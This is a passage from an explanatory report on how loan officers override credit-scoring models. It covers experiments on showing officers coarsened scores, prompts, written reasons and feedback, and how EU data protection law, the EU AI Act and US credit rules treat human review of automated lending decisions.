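The banking participants came from a panel of finance professionals and were not necessarily credit officers. They also chose between two people at a time instead of approving or rejecting each one. The fair model may still have had some bias because it used income, which could partly stand in for gender.

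### Overrides that add bias

An officer who can correct a biased model can also bring her own bias into the decision. For example, the microloan evaluators in Hu, Huang, Li and Lu's 2026 study in *Management Science* favoured women. The researchers wrote equations for how an evaluator decides and estimated them from actual decisions, which let them separate biased beliefs from biased preferences.

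Suppose a lender's cutoff for refusing applicants is a 20 percent risk of default, and a woman's true risk is 22 percent. An officer with biased beliefs thinks her risk is 18 percent and approves her. An officer with a biased preference knows it is 22 percent and approves her anyway, but would refuse a man with the same risk. A reliable score could correct the first officer's belief, but it would not change the second officer's preference, and an explanation might give the second officer a respectable reason for the override.

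Approval rates alone may not reveal the problem. In the maternity leave example, the model refused 300 women who were new to a job. One officer might favour women and approve half of the 300 without asking why they changed jobs. A second officer might ask, and approve the 200 who had returned from maternity leave.

| | Model alone | Officer who favours women | Officer who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
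| Women approved | 560 | 710 | 760 |
| Men approved | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Women approved at 12% risk | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Women approved at 34% risk | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Men approved at 34% risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first officer approved 50 women at a level of risk at which she refuses every man, and she still rejected 100 women who should have passed. She looks fairer than the second officer when judged by approval rates, because her decisions make the rates for men and women almost equal.

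## Can a lender improve overrides by changing what officers see or how they work?

Besides adding explanations, a lender can replace the model's exact score with a simpler signal. It can also change how officers work, for example by requiring them to decide before they see the recommendation, or to write down why they overrode it. Researchers have tested the simpler signal on lending staff in a randomised experiment. The evidence for the other changes is thinner, and some of it comes from outside lending.

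### Showing officers less of the score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 US loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, with an average of 12 years of experience, to approve or deny credit applications. The applications came from the records of Home Credit, a multinational lender, and showed eight figures, including the loan amount, income, time in the current job and three outside credit scores.

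Each specialist decided ten applications in each of five conditions. In one, they had no model. In another, they saw the model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they learned only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. Each correct approval or denial earned ten cents, so the best cutoff was 50. No condition included an explanation, so the experiment varied only the form of the model's output.

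| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and raw score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | *66%* |
| *For comparison: always following the model* | *82%* |

With the signal at 50, specialists were 4 points more accurate than with the raw score and 6 points more accurate than without the model. They took 42.6 seconds per application, about 7 percent less than with the raw score. The 4-point gain over the raw score has a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Adjusting for some applications being harder than others reduces the gain to 2.9 points, with a margin of about 2.7. The benefit is therefore probably real but could be small.

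A signal placed at the lender's own cutoff is the same as a recommendation to approve or reject. The experiment therefore found that a recommendation alone worked better than a probability alone. It did not test showing both together.

The threshold has to be right, since the signals at 30 and 70 did about as well as no model. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let specialists pick their own threshold, many chose one above 50. A lender that let its officers set the threshold could easily lose the benefit.

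### How less information can help

The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The model had every figure they had, so their own view added nothing useful to its estimate. They would have done best to follow the model every time.

An invented example shows why hiding the exact score can bring such an officer closer to the model. Suppose she forms her belief about repayment like this:

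belief = 0.6 × her own estimate + 0.4 × the model's estimate

In this example, the officer approves applicants she believes have more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. She gives six applicants a 40 percent chance each, but the model's estimates for them range from 20 to 95 percent. If she is told only whether an applicant's estimate is above or below 50 percent, she uses the average estimate for that group, which is 75 percent for those above and 30 percent for those below.

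| Model's estimate | Belief with raw score | Decision | Belief with signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | Reject | 36% | Reject |
| 40% | 40% | Reject | 36% | Reject |
| 55% | 46% | Reject | 54% | Approve |
| 60% | 48% | Reject | 54% | Approve |
| 90% | 60% | Approve | 54% | Approve |
| 95% | 62% | Approve | 54% | Approve |

With the raw scores, she wrongly overrides the model on the applicants scored 55 and 60, because their mildly favourable scores are too weak to change her mind. The signal groups those two with the applicants scored 90 and 95, and the group's average is high enough to persuade her. If the model's estimates are accurate, her expected accuracy rises from 68 to 73 percent.

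A signal at 70 would not help her, because it would put the applicants at 55 and 60 in the "below" group, whose average is 44, and she would still reject them.

Even the signal at 50 can do harm when the officer has a stronger view. If she thought each applicant had only a 25 percent chance of repaying, raw scores of 90 and 95 would raise her estimates to 51 and 53 percent, and she would approve both. If she were told only that the scores were above 50, her estimate for each would rise to 45 percent, and she would reject both. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how often officers are this sure. In the experiment, the gains were larger than the losses. The gains came mainly from approving creditworthy applicants whom specialists would otherwise have refused, especially when the specialists' own estimates were between 34 and 66 percent.

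Braghieri's *Paternalistic Information Design* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of simplification to work perfectly. The categories must be safe, meaning they lead a biased reader to the best action, and lossless, meaning they keep everything of value in the original information. The categories "above 50" and "below 50" are safe and lossless for the officer whose own estimate is 40 percent, but "above 50" is not safe for the officer whose estimate is 25 percent. Braghieri also shows that biased reading is hardest to fix in the decisions where information would be most valuable to an unbiased reader.

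### When the officer knows something extra

The categories leave out information the officer needs once she has useful knowledge of her own. Suppose she learns of a contract, like the bakery owner's, that triples the odds of repayment. If the model's estimate was 45 percent, the applicant's chance of repaying is now 71 percent and she should approve. If the estimate was 10 percent, the chance is now 25 percent and she should still reject. If she saw only "below 50," she couldn't tell these two cases apart.

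The main limit on this result is that Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists could not phone the applicant or visit the business. The signal therefore improved their decisions by getting them to override less. At the Chinese small-business lender, where officers spoke to each borrower, the same signal might prevent some of the best overrides. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have private information that the model cannot use, such as an interview.

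The closest evidence so far comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI model. The participants added knowledge of their own, but they gave their own judgement too much weight. When they had to make every decision, showing them the model's full probability worked best, though a three-level signal did about as well. This bias towards their own judgement is therefore not enough on its own to make a two-level signal the better choice.

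Showing officers three levels may suit lenders whose officers sometimes know more than the model. The officers would see which cases were close without having to interpret a number. US mortgage lenders already receive something similar from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated underwriting systems, which sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

If the designer could also automate some decisions, Agarwal and colleagues found it best to let the model decide the cases where it was confident and send people the rest. This resembles the gray zone strategy of large retail lenders. Showing people the model's output on the uncertain cases then added almost nothing, because an uncertain prediction contains little information. If a lender sends officers only borderline applications, how it presents the score may therefore matter less than what officers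 can find out for themselves.

Medical evidence supports giving people more facts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. A lender can use a score to decide where officers should look for such facts. *Out of Balance* studies company guidelines that pair a risk score with advice on whether the loan evaluator should meet the applicant by video call or face to face.

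### Who gained from the simpler signal

The signal at 50 helped some of Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists far more than others, as the table shows in percentage points. "Private knowledge" is how much information specialists believed they had that the model lacked, split at the median.

| | Gain over no model | Gain over raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Women | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Less belief in private knowledge | 7.4 | 3.6 |
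| More belief in private knowledge | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Men and women were about equally accurate without the model, and Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the difference that appeared with it to men's greater willingness to rely on AI advice. Specialists with fewer years in the job were 8 points less accurate than their more experienced colleagues without the model, but they made up about half of that gap with its help. The more experienced specialists gained less.

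In this experiment, anyone who followed the model more often would do better on average. The groups that gained most were the most willing to follow it, but that willingness would hurt them on applications where the model was wrong and they had the facts to know it. Experienced officers who resist a model may therefore be stubborn in a setting like this one, but their resistance may be correct in others.

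Because officers differ this much, a lender might do better to give each one the threshold that suits her. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to estimate that 55 percent would do best with the signal at 50, 30 percent with it at 70 and 15 percent with it at 30. They predicted that matching thresholds this way would bring a further gain of 2.5 points, but the prediction comes from a simulation based on only ten decisions per person in each condition.

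A second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), was meant to test the prediction by recruiting 200 to 300 loan staff and giving half of them personal thresholds. Its registration was last updated two weeks before the trial was due to end on 14 June 2025, and it lists the trial as ongoing, with no results.

### Reminding officers of their role and of the borrower

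A lender can leave the model's output unchanged and use a prompt to try to change how officers approach it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence, not specific to lending, that AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for decisions they make with its help. Ware, Raghu, Shao and Lu tried to counter this in two field experiments in microlending. Lu describes both in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, written when both papers were still under review.

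The first used a prompt that presented evaluators as the main authority in the decision. Those who saw it processed information more deeply, were more discerning about the algorithm's recommendations and felt more personally responsible. The abstract says these changes did not come "at the cost of decision efficacy", which is a weaker claim than saying that decisions improved. The evaluators may have thought harder and been about as accurate as before.

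The second asked evaluators to take the borrower's perspective and consider their circumstances. This made evaluators deliberate more conscientiously and improved their accuracy, though their responses differed between kinds of borrower. An officer who thinks about why the delivery driver's card balance is high might ask him, and learn about the van repair. The gain in accuracy matters because she might also feel sorry for him and approve a loan he can't repay.

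Neither abstract gives the number of evaluators or the size of any effect, so these prompts can't yet be compared with the 4 points from the simpler signal. To choose between the two approaches, a lender would need to know whether its officers override too often or follow too readily. The signal helps with the first problem, while a sense of authority is more useful for the second.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

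Officers in *The Power of Disagreement* all decided before they saw the recommendation, so that experiment can't show whether deciding first helped them.

Dreyfuss and Hoong showed specialists the application before the model's output in 90 percent of cases and after it in the other 10 percent. They also varied whether specialists had to state an estimate before seeing the second item. Neither the order nor the required estimate systematically affected the specialists' decisions.

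This is the most direct evidence from lending staff, but it is far from conclusive. Specialists saw the model's output first in only about 600 of the roughly 6,000 judgements they made with it, so the study could easily have missed an effect of three points. They also gave a probability, not a decision they might later feel obliged to defend. They had no useful information beyond the model's, so they had little reason to stick to a first judgement. Judging the case before seeing the output could matter more for an officer who has just spoken to the borrower.

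Recording a first judgement is useful even if it changes nothing, because the lender needs it to calculate the two reliance ratios. The record is still imperfect, since the committees at BancaMia decided differently once they expected to see a score.

Another option is to withhold the advice entirely from the person who makes the first assessment. Lu summarizes a field experiment in purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers worked harder when only managers saw the AI's recommendations, but when buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they put in less effort and costs rose. A bank could try this by showing the score only to the person who reviews the loan officer's proposal, though what works for managers checking purchase prices may not work for credit.

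### Requiring a written reason

Lenders commonly record why an officer overrode the model. None of the lending studies here randomly required a reason from some officers and not others, so the evidence on whether requiring one helps is indirect. At the Chinese small-business lender, Chen and colleagues found that overrides with long comments had larger estimated gains. Officers probably wrote more when they had more to say about a borrower, and requiring the others to write would not have given them more information.

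Requiring officers to write a reason may also change which overrides they attempt. Suppose an officer makes 60 overrides and 36 are right, so she removes 12 more errors than she adds. The requirement leads her to drop 20 of them. If only 6 of those 20 would have been right, she is left with 30 good overrides and 10 bad ones, and her net contribution rises to 20. But if 16 would have been right, because they rested on impressions she found hard to put into words, she is left with 20 good and 20 bad, and her net contribution falls to zero.

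The second outcome is a real risk because soft information is by definition hard to codify. Requiring reasons for overrides also makes following the model the easier choice. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which people face an extra penalty for mistakes made against an algorithm's advice. Under that penalty, withholding the advice when it is uncertain can improve decisions. A lender could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons on a random sample of cases where the officer agreed with the model.

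Writing notes also takes time. Specialists in the experiment took less than 45 seconds per application with the simple signal, so a one-minute note would more than double the time spent on each override. Officers under pressure may also make poor use of the information they record. *Making Sense of Soft Information* examines a US credit union where staff kept notes on their conversations with clients, and links the use of soft information to worse loans when officers were busy.

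### Feedback on past overrides

Telling officers how their earlier overrides turned out could, in principle, help them keep making good overrides and stop making bad ones. No lending experiment described here has tested this. Dreyfuss and Hoong told every specialist how well they had done in ten practice decisions and how accurate the model was, and the specialists still gave the model too little weight. Because everyone received this information, the experiment can't show whether it helped, only that a single round of feedback didn't solve the problem. They also review research on training people out of such biases, most of which finds little effect unless the training is extensive.

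Feedback on real loans would be slower and less complete. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so officers would learn about their wrong approvals but never about their wrong rejections. This could teach them to refuse more people without getting better at judging who will repay.

Chance would also mislead officers. If an officer approves 50 applicants against the model's advice and each has a 10 percent risk of default, 8 or more will default about one time in eight, giving her an observed default rate of at least 16 percent. Feedback pooled across a team and grouped by reason, such as "new contract" or "family support", would be more reliable than a personal score. The Chinese lender's decision to judge officers partly on 12 months of defaults gave them feedback as well as an incentive, and its results were mixed.

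### Taking away the override

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the model alone was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for specialists with the best signal. When officers know nothing that the model doesn't, removing their power to override improves accuracy more than anything a lender could show them.

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied loan consultants at a bank where an AI system made the lending decision and the consultants could not change it. The study is qualitative and examines how this affected the consultants' sense of their professional role, which accuracy figures leave out. It does not measure whether the bank's loans improved. A consultant who can no longer make the decision still meets the client and may still enter the client's data. If she disagrees with the system, she no longer has an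 official way to act on her disagreement, and the lender no longer has a record of it to learn from.

Borrowers may also repay less often when an algorithm replaces the officer. In a lending game in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), the lender either decided directly or delegated the decision to another person or an algorithm. Borrowers were less likely to repay after delegation, and the drop was larger when the lender had delegated to an algorithm. Borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort. The effect may be much smaller outside the laboratory, where borrowers also have debt collectors and credit records to think about. But a lender that assumes repayment doesn't depend on who approved the loan could overestimate the gain from removing the officer.

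## Does an officer's review count as human oversight in law?

A lender that takes away its officers' power to override also changes its legal position. In the EU, people have special rights when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, so those rights depend on whether an officer really takes part. US federal credit law gives applicants no general right to a human decision, but it requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal. Those reasons depend on whether the model or the officer turned the applicant down.

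### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Since *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU) usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a bank cannot safely assume that having an employee at the end of the process is enough to avoid this rule.

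A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

The CJEU considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The second condition was met because software had calculated the score, and the third because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision.

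The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

EU law prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. An officer may therefore make the original decision or review an automated refusal after the applicant objects.

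### The officer who almost never overrides

The Court set no minimum override rate and did not examine how bank staff reviewed applications. But its reasoning depends on how often a low score leads to refusal, which a lender's overall override rate does not measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 700 pass the cutoff and 300 fail, and the officer makes 30 overrides. The overall override rate is 3%. If all 30 overrides approve applicants who failed, 90% of low scores lead to refusal, but if all 30 refuse applicants who passed, every low score does.

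| Her 30 overrides | Override rate | Failing applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| All refuse people who passed | 3% | 300 of 300 |
| All approve people who failed | 3% | 270 of 300 |

In the first row, a failing score always leads to refusal, so the score determines the outcome as fully as it did for OQ. In the second, one in ten applicants with a failing score gets a loan. It is unclear from the judgment whether 90 percent counts as "almost all", but the second lender has a stronger argument than the first.

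If a lender uses a gray zone and its software automatically rejects the lowest-scoring 200 of the 300, the officer sees only the other 100. If she approves 30 of those, that is good evidence that she reviews them properly, but it does not help the lender justify the 200 refusals that no officer considered.

The SCHUFA case involved an outside agency, and the Court worried about a gap because three parties were involved. When a lender runs its own model, the more direct question is whether its final decision was solely automated even though an officer signed it. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

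A low override rate doesn't prove that an officer is rubber-stamping, because she may study every file and agree with an accurate model. A lender that told officers to override more often just to look compliant could easily make its decisions worse, since the specialists Dreyfuss and Hoong studied would have made better decisions by always following the model.

A lender could better show that a review was real by recording what the officer thought before she saw the recommendation, what she checked, and whether new facts changed her mind. It could also give her old applications on which the model is known to be wrong, mixed in with the new ones, and see whether she catches the mistakes. Neither EU judgment requires these steps, but they test her review more directly than counting overrides.

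### What the applicant can ask to know

Anyone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

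The CJEU held that applicants have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought CK needed much more: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, the ranges of data that earn the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

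The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK, and did not rule on feature attributions.

The explanation must help the person contest the decision, so a faithful but unreadable list of reasons would fail. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court. The authority or court then balances the competing interests, according to MLex's summary of the ruling, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

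If an officer takes a real part in the decision, it may no longer count as solely automated. The applicant may then lose her right to an explanation under this part of the GDPR.

### What the AI Act requires of the officer and the lender

The EU AI Act partly closes that gap. It classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from those used to detect fraud. A model that scores only companies falls outside this category. Under Article 86, a person can ask the lender to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so an officer's involvement does not remove the right.

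Article 14 deals with oversight. It requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
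- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 also requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The loan consultants studied by Strich and colleagues would not fit this description because they could not change the AI system's decisions.

These articles concern what an officer is able to do, and they don't set an override rate or a share of model errors that she must catch. Oversight can therefore look adequate but work badly. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased model despite a warning, and more detailed explanations made participants in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment worse at spotting faulty logic.

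An officer's authority can also be mainly formal. At the Chinese small-business lender, officers could change every term of a loan, but a screen in the meeting room showed how far each of them was from the approval target. A European lender with a similar screen would struggle to argue that it supported its officers in turning applicants down.

### When the EU duties apply

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, which include credit-scoring systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*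 by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, so some existing scoring models may stay outside the rules for longer. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus also clarified who benefits from the grace period.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. If a borrower relied on Article 86 before December 2027, the lender would probably dispute that it applied.

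Two other changes already affect lenders. The Act used to require them to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now requires them to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus lets lenders use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to specific reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The official interpretation of Regulation B also covers lenders that combine a score with an officer's judgement.

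| How the refusal came about | Where the stated reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed on the score | Factors in the score |
| The applicant passed on the score, but the officer refused | Factors the officer reviewed |
| The score fell in a gray band and the officer then refused | Both |

The second row is a high-side override. Suppose the delivery driver pays down his card and passes the cutoff, but the officer refuses him after learning that his work contract ends next month. If the lender's software automatically prints the model's main reasons, his notice might list card utilisation and a short credit history, neither of which led to the refusal. To write an accurate notice, the lender has to know why the officer overrode the model.

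The CFPB, the US federal consumer finance regulator, addressed credit refusals based on complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As the law firm Krieg DeVault quotes it, a lender could not excuse itself by saying its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". A later circular warned lenders against relying on the reasons in sample forms when those reasons did not fit the case. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

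The withdrawal of the circulars did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations, as NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, points out. A lender with an opaque model must still give specific and accurate reasons, but it can no longer rely on the circulars as the agency's view of how to do so.

### Do US supervisors still expect banks to track overrides?

US bank supervisors used to tell banks directly to monitor overrides. In its bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC (1997) told national banks to review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides", and listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had found. Guidance on model risk from 2011 went further by telling banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and analyse how they turned out. It noted that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant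 that the model needed revision.

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, and the OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin. The new guidance's sections on model use, validation, monitoring and governance don't mention overrides. They describe comparing a model's output with real outcomes, listening to its users, and documenting exceptions, all of which could cover overrides. The supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

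The April bulletin did not rescind the OCC's credit card lending handbook, which gives more specific advice on tracking overrides by reason and analyst. Regulation B is binding, and for consumer loans it generally requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate an application for 25 months. That would include an officer's note if she relied on it. A bank that stopped recording overrides would therefore risk understanding its model poorly and being unable to show why it refused someone.

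### Can one explanation serve the applicant, the officer and the auditor?

The applicant needs to understand a refusal and challenge it. Before any refusal, the officer needs help deciding whether to follow a recommendation. An auditor from the bank or its supervisor needs to know whether the model and the officers perform properly across many cases.

One sentence from the driver's case shows how hard it is to satisfy all three: "Your card utilisation was 75 percent, and we would have approved you below 66 percent." This might well be enough for the applicant under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. In the United States it could be incomplete, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason and his short credit history also raised his score. A US notice could list both factors without telling him how low his utilisation needed to be for approval.

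The officer would learn too little from that sentence. She also needs to know that the estimated risk was 23 percent against a cutoff of 20, that the applicant's regular income counted in his favour, and which relevant facts the model never received. She needs reasons for recommended approvals too, because some of those borrowers will default and approved applicants get no refusal notice. Even a fuller list may not help her, as the field experiments found when officers had only a small file.

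The sentence is almost useless to the auditor, who would need the model version, the exact inputs, the baseline behind any feature attributions, the officer's decision and reason, and whether the borrower repaid. The auditor would also need to compare groups of applicants to check for discrimination. But if the lender sent all of this to the driver, it would repeat the mistake the CJEU identified with formulas and long technical descriptions.

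Separate explanations are therefore more practical, as long as the lender produces them from the same stored record of the decision. Otherwise they may contradict each other. The Austrian court found signs of this in CK's case. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit was good, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated it too weak.
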